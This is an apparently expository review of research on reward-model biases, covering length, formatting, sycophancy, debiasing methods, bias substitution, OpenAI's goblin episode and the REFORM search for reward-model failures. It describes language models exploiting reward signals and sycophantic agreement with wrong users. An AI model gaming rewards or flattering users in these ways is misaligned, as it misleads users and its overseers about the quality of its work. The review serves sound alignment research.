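Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measure five features of a response: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, and the share of its words that also appear in the question. For each feature, they split RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, into pairs where the better response has more of it and pairs where it has less. FsfairX chose correctly in 95.1 per cent of pairs when the better response was longer, but in only 77.9 per cent when it was shorter. It chose correctly in 90.8 per cent of pairs when the better response had more exclamation marks and 71.1 per cent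 when it had fewer. A smaller model, GRM, was almost equally accurate when the better response was longer (89.9 per cent) or shorter (89.3 per cent), but it also did worse when the better response had fewer exclamation marks. Here too, the pairs in the two groups differ in other ways, including difficulty, so the gaps don't measure how much one exclamation mark moves the score.

### Repairing a bias that has a name

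Once researchers have named a bias, they can collect examples with and without the attribute and use them to find where the reward model represents it. This takes much less compute than retraining the model.

Fein and colleagues start with the reward model's internal state at the end of a response, a long list of numbers h that the last layer turns into a score. To repair length bias, they average h over padded correct answers, average it over concise ones, subtract, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from every new response:

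h′ = h − α (p·h) p,

where p·h measures how far h points along p, and α, usually 1, sets how much of it to remove. If the last layer is linear, with score w·h + b, this changes the score by −α (p·h)(w·p). Suppose w·p is 0.5, a padded answer has p·h = 3 and a concise one has p·h = 1. The repair takes 1.5 points from the padded answer and 0.5 from the concise one, which removes the 1-point advantage that the padding had brought.

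The repair worked well for length and hedging. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, though Skywork-Llama-8B's rose only from 67.7 to 69.8. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7 to 46.6, about as low as its accuracy on concise answers, so its preference for padding had hidden its inability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. After the repair, hedging lowered accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Order bias fell clearly in only some of the models. Applying the length, order and hedging repairs together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

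Removing too much can do harm. In a related test, the researchers checked whether each reward model favoured the label "high confidence" on answers it had got right. Full removal raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference for confident answers had partly reflected correctness.

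The repair worked poorly on sycophancy. On BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, removing the agreement direction cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B gave in to a wrong user from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, but the rate at which a correct user successfully corrected the model also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. With AllenAI-Llama-8B on the mathematics questions, the rate of giving in to wrong users rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent. In most of the models, a simple classifier using the internal states could barely distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement, which suggests that both lie along the same direction, so removing one removes the other.

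Fein and colleagues also class model style as resistant, because it is mixed up with content and varies with the prompt. Their evidence for this is weaker. A classifier could partly recognise style, and removing one direction reduced its accuracy to near chance, much as it did for length.

CIRM, a method by Shinoda and colleagues, repairs individual neurons in the network. It correlates each neuron's activity with the five format counts on 500 validation examples and picks the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. When the model scores a new response, CIRM sets each of these neurons to its median activity, so that it contributes the same amount to every response. Most of the selected neurons are in the early layers, which suggests that the model detects formatting before it processes much of the meaning.

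CIRM had mixed results. It reduced the share of training pairs in which GRM chose the longer response from 54.9 to 51.7 per cent. For FsfairX, that share hardly changed, from 63.2 to 63.4 per cent, and accuracy on RewardBench pairs with a shorter better response rose only from 77.9 to 78.0 per cent. A plain penalty of 0.001 points per character raised that accuracy to 85.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the longer response was better. CIRM altered 1.7 per cent of GRM's neurons but only 0.085 per cent of FsfairX's, which may explain the difference. Language models trained on labels from the repaired reward models won more comparisons in most cases, as judged by another language model. Shinoda and colleagues say it is unclear how well the method would work on biases other than the five they studied.

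Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the internal state alone and edit only w, the weights of the last layer:

w′ = w − λ (w·C)/(C·C) C,

where C is the direction for an attribute and λ the strength of the edit. If C is the p of the previous method and λ = α, then w′·h equals w·h − α (w·p)(p·h), the same score that Fein and colleagues' repair gives. The two methods differ in how they find the direction and the strength, and in how they decide which repairs to apply.

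BiasReducer takes seven attributes as input: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It trains a small auxiliary network on the differences between preferred and rejected responses, with one output for each attribute. Text measurements such as word counts tie each output to its attribute, and for most attributes controlled rewrites show which direction of the output means more of the attribute. A further output captures changes that all the rewrites share. This also addresses the side-effect problem that the double rewrite solves. C is the covariance between the internal state and the attribute's output. Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes scores the most without lowering validation accuracy by more than a set limit.

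For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they vary with the scores and by how much each edit would change those scores. It doesn't need to know which responses people preferred. One version applies the top-ranked edit and the other combines several edits. On average over five reward models, the combined version raised accuracy on three tests of superficial bias from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent, from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent and from 67.0 to 73.9 per cent. It also beat two forms of retraining on average.

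The largest gain needs careful interpretation because Liu and colleagues built the second test from pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response with no more formatting, so almost any edit that lowers the value of length will help. Even after the repair, the models did about as well as guessing. The training results are more persuasive. When Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with an edited reward model, its answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and a judge rated them slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29. The judge also found less sycophancy, but this doesn't contradict Fein and colleagues, because the measure doesn't check whether the model still agrees with users who are right.

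Liu and colleagues' claim that the method works without naming the target bias in advance is true of the choice among the seven attributes, but the seven come from earlier research.

### Where a repaired bias can go

A repair can fix the attribute it targets and still make the trained language model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in a response. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the training pressure moved from length to confidence, since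 hedges take up words and reward models tend to give them lower scores. The experiment doesn't rule out other reasons why shorter answers might be less accurate.

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably tell a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. To show this, they construct four cases with identical test data but different starting language models. Training against the repaired reward model succeeds cleanly in the first case, succeeds but shifts another bias in the second, fails by substituting another bias in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth.

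To tell them apart, a researcher has to train a language model on the repaired reward, or at least use the reward to select among a model's responses, and then measure quality and the other biases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none with all of these results reported. When they retested the direction-removal method with best-of-64 selection, it improved the chosen responses for four of the five reward models and made them worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

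They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy after any repair. This is also a list, and they acknowledge that a bias could still move to an attribute that nobody is measuring.

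## Why a fixed list may not carry over to new models and data

An attribute list contains only what people suspected when they wrote it. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that this makes attribute-based discovery impractical in many settings, because nobody knows in advance which attributes a new reward model will misjudge. Their argument has three steps:

1. People choose the attributes before the search for failures begins.
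2. What a reward model gets wrong depends on its architecture, its training method and its preference data.
3. A list made for one reward model and dataset will therefore miss failures in others.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 2 is an empirical claim, and several groups have published evidence for it.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose one reward model gives too much credit for long answers and another gives too little. They fail on different responses, but a researcher whose list includes length will catch both failures by testing longer and shorter versions. The conclusion also needs the premise that new models and new data bring failures caused by attributes that aren't on the list. Evidence for this premise is much harder to find than evidence that reward models differ.

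### Same architecture, different training data

The two small DeBERTa reward models that Jiang and colleagues tested, v1 and v2, share an architecture and differ only in their training data. OpenAssistant trained v2 on the harmlessness data and v1 on other data. Jiang and colleagues ranked the fifteen attributes by flip rate for each model, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Fifteen attributes form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. For each pair, the researcher checks whether both rankings put the same attribute ahead. If there are no ties,

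tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 105.

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Two random rankings of fifteen items give 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The table shows the results for all three reward models in the study.

| Data | Response edited | v1 and v2 | v1 and Pythia | v2 and Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Higher-scoring | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
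| Harmlessness | Lower-scoring | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Helpfulness | Higher-scoring | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Helpfulness | Lower-scoring | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| HelpSteer2 | Higher-scoring | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| HelpSteer2 | Lower-scoring | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The 0.16 in the top row means that v1 and v2 put about 61 pairs of attributes in the same order and 44 in the opposite order, which could easily happen by chance. In that test, v2 reacted most to harmlessness, avoid-to-answer, sensitivity and neutrality, as its training data would suggest. OpenAssistant trained neither v1 nor Pythia on the harmlessness data, and the agreement between their rankings was 0.68 even though their architectures differ, so in this case training data mattered more than architecture.

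The effect appears in only one dataset and one direction of editing. In the other five rows, tau between v1 and v2 was 0.54 to 0.79. The true differences may be larger, because Jiang and colleagues dropped every comparison on which the three models disagreed. Tau also doesn't measure the size of the flip rates. When the researchers improved the lower-scoring HelpSteer2 responses, Pythia was much more sensitive than the other two models to every attribute, though the order of its attributes was fairly similar.

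The result supports step 2 for training data but provides little evidence for the extra premise, because the list included every attribute that distinguished v2.

### The same reward model on different prompts

A reward model's preferences can also vary with the kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues measured how Skywork-V2-8B responds to seven kinds of formatting, such as bold text, lists and emojis. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, it favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides to everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists.

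An average over many topics can hide an effect like this. If a share w of the prompts belongs to each topic, the overall effect of attribute A is

R(A) = w₁R₁(A) + w₂R₂(A) + …,

where R₁(A) is the effect on the first topic, and so on. Suppose that 5 per cent of prompts ask for a how-to guide, that lists add 1.0 to the score there, and that they subtract 0.1 everywhere else. The overall effect is 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045, which suggests a slight dislike of lists. A researcher who tested lists only on the broad mixture would conclude that they were harmless and might drop them from the list.

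The preference for lists isn't necessarily a failure, since numbered steps suit a how-to guide. The same reward model's preference for triple spaces is more clearly a failure because nobody wants them. Wang and colleagues measured that bias on all their topics and found it on most, but not all, conversational prompts that ask for plain text. This is why they search for biases one topic at a time.

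In their proof about repairs, Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to its scores. They stress that these coefficients depend on the dataset as well as the reward model. If length is the only feature, the coefficient is essentially the slope of a straight line through the scores. Suppose a reward model gives −1 to a 100-word answer, 0 to a 200-word answer and −1 to a 300-word answer. On a dataset of 100-word and 200-word answers, the slope is +1 point per 100 words, so the model seems to favour length. On a dataset of 200-word and 300-word answers, the slope for the same model is −1 point per 100 words, so it seems to favour brevity.

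Liu and colleagues used BiasReducer to measure the practical effect of this. They compared choosing one correction separately for each dataset with always using the correction that had worked best on the original data. The table shows the average gain in accuracy across five reward models, in percentage points.

| Test | Same correction everywhere | Correction chosen for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
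| RM-Bench-Hard | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Choosing the attributes afresh helped a lot on two tests and made little difference on RM-Bench-Hard. The attributes chosen also differed between reward models. So the most important attribute changes with the data, but in this experiment it was always one of the seven on BiasReducer's list.

### What a reward model inherits from its base model

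A reward model keeps some habits of the language model it was built from, even after preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They asked 54 variations of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. They then looked at two groups of words that psychologists had compiled, one about agency (individual achievement), including "success" and "skills", and one about communion (relationships with others), including "love" and "friends".

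The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the models differ in what they reward. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

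These ten models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, used the same preference data and settings for both, and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies, then stayed about the same. With more data, about 100,000 preference pairs, the Llama and Gemma models ended up close together, and it made little difference which of two datasets the pairs came from. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

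The same difference appears in the base models before any preference training. To measure it, Christian and colleagues treat the gap between two language models as if it were a reward. If p is the probability that Gemma gives an answer and q is the probability that Llama gives it, log(q/p) plays the same role as the score in direct preference optimisation. Used alone, it exaggerates the importance of words that neither model would ever say. A word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million gets log(1,000) ≈ 6.9, far more than a word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, which gets 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply by the average probability:

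score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

This gives 0.22 for the common word and about 0.000003 for the rare one. On the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of the roughly 85,500 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

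This is good evidence that the base model matters, but it isn't evidence of failure, because people disagree about whether freedom or love is greater and neither ranking is wrong. One-word answers also differ greatly from what chatbots usually write, although Christian and colleagues report similar patterns in earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several words. Still, none of Jiang and colleagues' fifteen attributes would cover a difference between achievement and relationships, and a list based on one family of models might never mention it.

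Fein and colleagues found different errors in two reward models, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B, which came from the same training pipeline but different base models. Skywork-Llama-8B sided more often with users who were wrong, but Skywork-Qwen-8B was worse at matching confidence to correctness, so neither was simply more biased. Most fixed lists would have caught both problems, though, because they include sycophancy and overconfidence.

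The evidence that training method matters is weaker. Christian and colleagues also examined two reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, whose developers had added a loss term to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. The two models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, over six times as many as had nearly closed the gap with ordinary training. The extra term may explain this, but the data differed too, and Christian and colleagues say only a more targeted experiment could settle the question.

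### ChatGPT's goblins

Only failures that nobody had listed can support the extra premise. The best-documented case outside a laboratory is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI traced to the reward it used for the "Nerdy" personality.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, so staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

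Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, which made them about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same task that didn't, and the comparison pointed to the Nerdy reward.

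That reward applied only to the Nerdy setting, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs generated without that setting. OpenAI thinks reinforcement learning spread the habit, and that some of the resulting text went into later training data and strengthened it. In the data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many more mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction about goblins to the prompt in Codex.

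None of the attribute lists described so far would have led anyone to test for goblins. The closest of Jiang and colleagues' fifteen attributes is engagement, but a reward for playfulness should score engaging answers higher, so a researcher who saw that result would have thought the reward was working as intended. A language model asked to make answers more engaging might have added a goblin by itself, as GPT-4o added "the hell" to make answers ruder, but somebody would still have had to notice the pattern.

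The case is limited evidence because OpenAI calls the cause a reward signal but doesn't explain how it computed that signal, which may not have come from a reward model of the kind discussed here. The case also shows how useful a named attribute can be. Once someone had noticed the problem and the safety researcher had added two words, including "goblin", to the check, the words were simple to measure, and comparing outputs with and without them led to the cause.

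Researchers have found other unlisted failures, including the triple spaces and the sensitivity to the order of answer options that Fein and colleagues found. That sensitivity depends mostly on how the question presents the options. Jiang and colleagues' method edits only responses, so it would miss this failure however long the list was.

### Coverage and cost

The claim that attribute lists don't scale can mean that they cover too little or that they cost too much.

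Coverage gets harder because attributes can act together. Fifteen attributes form 105 pairs and 455 sets of three, and adding a sixteenth creates 15 new pairs. The pairs don't need testing if the effects add up, so that a reward model that gives 0.5 for length and 0.3 for politeness gives 0.8 for both. But a reward model could also give 1.0 to answers that are both long and confident and nothing to answers that are only one of these. A researcher who starts from short, hesitant answers and changes one attribute at a time, as Jiang and colleagues do, would then find no effect. Effects can also depend on the kind of prompt. Fifteen attributes on the 20 topics that Wang and colleagues used give 300 combinations, and the preference for lists in how-to guides shows that at least some of these matter. Even testing every combination wouldn't reveal a preference for an attribute that isn't on the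 list.

The number of model calls is easier to calculate. Rewriting both responses once for each of 15 attributes, over 1,000 comparisons, takes 15 × 2 × 1,000 = 30,000 rewrites. Finding the relevant words in each response takes another 2,000 calls to GPT-4o. Testing all 105 pairs of attributes would take 210,000 rewrites. Pathmanathan and Huang want to find failures in bulk to retrain the reward model, and they generate new responses for 5 per cent of its training pairs. For their smaller dataset that is about 2,127 pairs, which would take some 64,000 rewrites with a list of 15 attributes. They object to the expense of so many calls to a large language model, so they limited their own comparison to one round of rewriting.

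Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for 50,000 rewrites of film reviews, so 30,000 would cost about $36 at that rate. Longer answers and instructions would raise the price, but probably not enough to stop a company that trains its own reward models. Coverage is a more serious problem than cost, because a company can't work out which attributes to list just by spending more.

Researchers can also test a new reward model on the same data by scoring the existing rewrites, which costs far less than writing new ones. Jiang and colleagues' method allows this only in part, because it tells GPT-4o to worsen whichever response the original reward model scored higher. If a new model ranks the two responses in the opposite order, the edit worsens the response it already ranks lower and can't reverse the ranking. Two reward models that each agree with 70 per cent of the human labels, and make their mistakes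 independently, would agree with each other on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of comparisons. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so they are likely to agree more often. Rewrites that add or remove an attribute, like those of Reber and colleagues, avoid the problem because they don't depend on the ranking.

New data always needs new rewrites, since each rewrite is an edit of a particular response. This matters most in training, where the responses change as the language model learns, so rewrites of earlier responses may not help much in predicting how the reward model will score later ones.

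### What a list still offers

One reply to Pathmanathan and Huang is that people can change the list to suit the data, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, for instance by adding particular kinds of harm. GPT-4o can draft additions quickly, but nearly all the attributes it suggested for the original list were general qualities, so it may suggest mostly general qualities for new data too.

BiasReducer is an easier way to adapt a list to new models and data. With a sample of 100 unlabelled examples, it selected the same attributes as with the full dataset in 89 per cent of trials, and with 200 examples it did so in 97 per cent. On JudgeBiasBench, its selection included the best available correction in 86 per cent of cases. However, it only selects relevant attributes from an existing list and doesn't add new ones.

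Old biases are also worth testing for because they persist, though sometimes in reverse, as the audit by Fein and colleagues found. Listing the attribute as "length" still works for the newer models that penalise padded answers, whereas listing it as "favours long answers" would test for a bias in the wrong direction.

A named attribute also explains a failure, which an example alone does not. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds failures without explaining them, and that explaining them would take further analysis of attributes. They say they care more about finding many failures than about explaining each one, and they don't claim to find them all.

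Explanations can reveal a problem even when a reward model ranks the responses correctly. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a user asks about a phone number. Both v1 and v2 correctly scored a response that kept the owner's details private above one that tried to find them. v1's ranking reversed when GPT-4o made the better response less appropriate, less assertive or less relevant. Among the five attributes that lowered v2's score most, only sensitivity and informativeness reversed its ranking. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2 had a more trustworthy basis for its choice and that v1 hadn't detected the privacy problem. The conclusion about v1 is a little too strong, because the sensitivity rewrite also reversed v1's ranking.

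## Searching with the reward model's own score

REFORM, a method by Pathmanathan and Huang, uses the reward model's score while a language model is still writing the response, whereas attribute-based discovery scores a response after changing it. A policy proposes a few possible next words, and REFORM checks how each would change the score and keeps one that moves it in the wrong direction. Nobody has to name an attribute beforehand. REFORM then adds the failure cases it finds to the training data and retrains the reward model.

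### Steering a response token by token

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. Controlled decoding changes how the software picks, without changing the model. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues trained a separate scorer to estimate the reward an unfinished response would get once finished, then used it to steer a frozen language model towards high rewards. According to *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), one advantage is that developers don't have to retrain the language model whenever the preference data changes.

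REFORM uses the same kind of steering to find responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Pathmanathan and Huang's workshop paper states the overall goal as

y* = the response y that maximises log π(y | x, c) − λ L(r(x, y), c).

Here x is the prompt, c is the class the response should belong to (preferred or non-preferred), and π is a policy that writes responses of that class. The first term keeps the text plausible. The second term, weighted by λ, steers the search toward failure cases because L is small when the reward contradicts the class. The response also has to stay in its class.

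The policy keeps the search on responses of the intended quality, whether good or bad. To find good responses with low scores, Pathmanathan and Huang use a policy aligned with the preference data, which will usually decline a dangerous request. To find bad responses with high scores, they train another policy on the same data with the labels swapped, so that it learns to write the kind of response people rejected. A researcher can also skip this training and steer an ordinary language model with the reward model, but the resulting policy may share the reward model's mistakes.

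At each step the policy proposes its five most probable next tokens. Write y for the response so far and t for a candidate token. For a false negative, REFORM chooses the t that minimises

r(x, y + t) − α log π(t | x, y),

and for a false positive it chooses the t that maximises

r(x, y + t) + α log π⁻(t | x, y),

where π⁻ is the policy trained on swapped labels. The second term in each formula is a fluency term, which counts against unlikely tokens, and α sets its weight.

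### One choice in numbers

Suppose the aligned policy is answering the earlier question about reading a partner's messages in secret. It has written "I can't help, because reading your partner's messages in secret is" and now proposes five tokens. The probabilities and rewards below are invented, and α is 0.5.

| Next token | Probability | Reward | Reward − 0.5 log p | Reward + 0.5 log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
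| wrong | 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| illegal | 0.30 | 1.7 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| a | 0.10 | 1.5 | 2.65 | 0.35 |
| WRONG | 0.04 | 0.1 | 1.71 | −1.51 |
| wr | 0.01 | −0.2 | 2.10 | −2.50 |

"WRONG" has the lowest value in the fourth column, so the search selects it and moves on to the next token. If the search used reward alone, it would select the fragment "wr", which is probably the start of a misspelling. The fragment lowers the reward by 0.3 more than "WRONG" does, but it is four times less likely, which adds 0.5 × log 4 ≈ 0.69 to its value.

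The fluency term needs a minus sign when the search minimises, and the workshop paper has one. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), a longer version of that paper, has a plus sign instead. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so adding it lowers the total most for the least likely tokens. The search then picks "wr" by a wide margin, as the last column shows, and the term meant to keep the text readable makes it less readable. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the code in the appendix favours likelier tokens.

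The search's choice also depends on the weight α. With these numbers, it picks "WRONG" when α is between about 0.22 and 0.70. Below that range it picks the fragment, and above it, it picks the ordinary "wrong", which leads to a normal refusal and no failure case.

The code also differs from the formula in that it has no α and doesn't take the minimum. It uses a softmax to convert the five negated rewards into probabilities, and does the same with the policy's own five probabilities. It then adds the two sets, applies the softmax again and draws a token at random. With the default temperature of 0.6, the tokens in the table would have these chances: "wr" 32 per cent, "WRONG" 22, "wrong" 17, "illegal" 15 and "a" 14. The policy itself would write "wr" only once in a hundred times. Drawing such unlikely tokens this often may be why the printed failure cases contain so many misspellings.

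### Why a score for unfinished text is only a proxy

Ideally, the search would score each candidate token by the average reward of the finished responses that could follow it. Estimating this directly would require generating many continuations of every candidate and scoring them all. REFORM instead scores the unfinished response as if it were complete. Pathmanathan and Huang justify this by citing an earlier study that found it worked in practice, and they acknowledge that it is imperfect in theory.

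The Bradley–Terry loss compares only finished responses, so training never directly tests the score of an unfinished one. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* shows that reward models trained on full sequences are not compatible with scoring partial ones. Suppose a search for low scores is choosing between two tokens. The first gives an unfinished response that scores 0.2 and the second gives one that scores 0.9, so the search takes the first. If the policy usually finishes the first response well, for a final score of 2.0, and the second in a way that the reward model dislikes, for a final score of −1.5, the search has missed a failure.

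Mudgal and colleagues address this with their separate scorer. They have the language model finish many responses, score the finished versions, and train the scorer to predict those scores from the beginnings of the responses. This takes more computation and doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* finds that this method and two other ways of training a scorer for partial text can all prefer a next token that isn't the best one. An average can also hide the responses that a search for failures is meant to find, since a token whose continuations average 1.0 might have one that scores −4.

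Inaccurate scores for unfinished text matter less in REFORM than they would in a chatbot, because the reward model scores every response again once it is finished. REFORM keeps only the responses whose final scores reverse the ranking of the pair. Inaccurate early scores can make the search miss failures, but they can't make it count a correctly ranked response as a failure.

Errors about the class of a response are more dangerous. The policy always proposes five tokens, even if some are very unlikely. At the start of a refusal, it might give "No" a probability of 97 per cent and "Sure" only 0.2 per cent, and "Sure" could still be among the five. If the search chose "Sure", the policy might go on to write harmful advice. A low score for that advice would be correct, but the final check would record it as a failure, and the repair would then train the reward model to score the harmful advice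 highly. The fluency term makes this less likely. With α at 0.5, the search would choose "Sure" over "No" only if "Sure" lowered the reward by about 3.1 points more.

### Refusals that the reward model disliked

The most striking printed failure case is the misspelt refusal discussed earlier, which scored −1.21 against 2.08 for the rejected response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap corresponds to a predicted 96 per cent chance that people would prefer the rejected response. Both of the dataset's responses help with the cyberattack, so the refusal that the search found is better than either of the two that people had compared.

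Two other examples are less clearly failures of the reward model. In one, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. People had preferred a suggestion of glitter or confetti, which scored 3.23, to one of dirt or cat litter, which scored 0.73. REFORM wrote a long, misspelt refusal that scored −3.56. The refusal is harmless, but so was the preferred answer, and some people would find the suggestion of dirt or cat litter more useful than a refusal. In the other example, from a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 14B, the user asks for the address of the dark web. The rejected response, which names some software and warns about malicious content, scored 2.83, and REFORM's rambling refusal scored −3.94. Many people would rank those two responses as the reward model did.

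Both examples depend on treating a refusal as a preferred response whatever the question. That works for a request about a cyberattack but less well for one about a prank. If many of the failure cases are like the last two, the repair will make the reward model favour unnecessary refusals.

Pathmanathan and Huang's measure of class doesn't settle the matter. They ask Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and compare the variant's rating with the original's. A variant as harmful as the original gets a class score of 1, and a variant at the other end of the scale gets 0. In the cyberattack case, the paper's best example, the original preferred response was harmful and the variant was a refusal, so this measure, taken literally, would give the variant a class score near 0.

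### The comparison with rewriting

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with two rewriting methods on 512 test examples from each of two datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University. One method has a large language model randomly perturb a response. The other uses Jiang and colleagues' prompts, with one attribute per rewrite. Besides the class score, they measured readability, based on how well the older language model GPT-2 predicts the text, and the share of test prompts for which the new response reverses the ranking.

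REFORM did better than both baselines at finding preferred responses with low scores, a task on which the baselines failed. It did about as well as they did at finding non-preferred responses with high scores. Pathmanathan and Huang present these results as radar charts without exact figures, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The attribute prompts described earlier probably explain much of this pattern. They tell the editor to improve the lower-scoring response. If GPT-4o or Gemini makes a harmful answer clearer or more informative, the answer is still harmful, and a reward model that now scores it above a refusal has failed. The prompts also tell the editor to make the higher-scoring response worse, so the edited response will tend to deserve its lower score, but a false negative requires a response that stays good while its score falls.

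This also reconciles the result with the high coverage that Jiang and colleagues reported, where edits to the higher-scoring response reversed the ranking in about four-fifths of comparisons. They counted every reversal, including the correct ones, and needed only one success in fifteen attempts per comparison. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of reversing the ranking, at least one of the fifteen would succeed 1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79 per cent of the time. Pathmanathan and Huang ran a single round of rewriting, and their breakdown by attribute covers only eight of the fifteen attributes. Their reward models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, were also much larger than those in the coverage experiment.

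Their reversal rate also needs care because it counts a preferred response as misjudged if it scores below the non-preferred response in its pair, even if no one has changed it. The reward model trained on HH-RLHF ranks 36.7 per cent of unedited test pairs against the label, and the one trained on BeaverTails ranks 31.3 per cent against it. A method that returned every preferred response unchanged would therefore score about 0.37 and 0.31 on this measure, with a perfect class score. Only the excess over those figures is evidence that a method finds new failures.

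The workshop paper describes the comparison as equal-budget. Both methods do get the same number of responses, but REFORM gets far more feedback from the reward model. It queries the reward model 500 times to write a 100-token response, while the baseline's rewrites are first scored once they are complete. A stronger baseline would ask the editing model for many rewrites and return the one with the best score, or show the editor each score and let it try again. Without that test, the comparison is good evidence that feedback from the reward model helps, but weaker evidence that the attribute list limited the baseline.

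### A weakness in Qwen that Mistral lacked

Pathmanathan and Huang applied REFORM to reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The search found examples that exploited a multilingual weakness in the Qwen models, but it found no such weakness in the Mistral models. The usual lists of attributes don't cover this failure. For example, the list of Jiang and colleagues has no attribute for the language of a response, and a researcher who had tested only Mistral models would have had little reason to add one.

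This supports the claim that failures depend on the model, but it is a single observation. Pathmanathan and Huang report no count of such examples and no controlled test, such as comparing scores for the same refusals in several languages. The two reward models differ in both size and origin, so either could be the cause. The random baseline could not have found the weakness, because its prompt limits the editor to English text and common punctuation.

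### Retraining on the failure cases

To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang search only around the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, where the model agrees most strongly with the label. They chose these pairs because an earlier study of data poisoning by Pathmanathan and others found that low-loss pairs strongly influence reward learning, even though the model seems to have the least left to learn from them.

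For each of these pairs, REFORM generates a variant of each response. Suppose the preferred response scores 4.0 and the other −1.0. The gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.007, so the pair has almost no effect on further training. If the search generates a harmless variant of the preferred response that scores −2.0, REFORM adds a new pair that labels this variant as better than the response at −1.0. The loss on that pair is 1.31, nearly 200 times as large. REFORM likewise pairs the variant of the other response with the original preferred response, which it labels as better.

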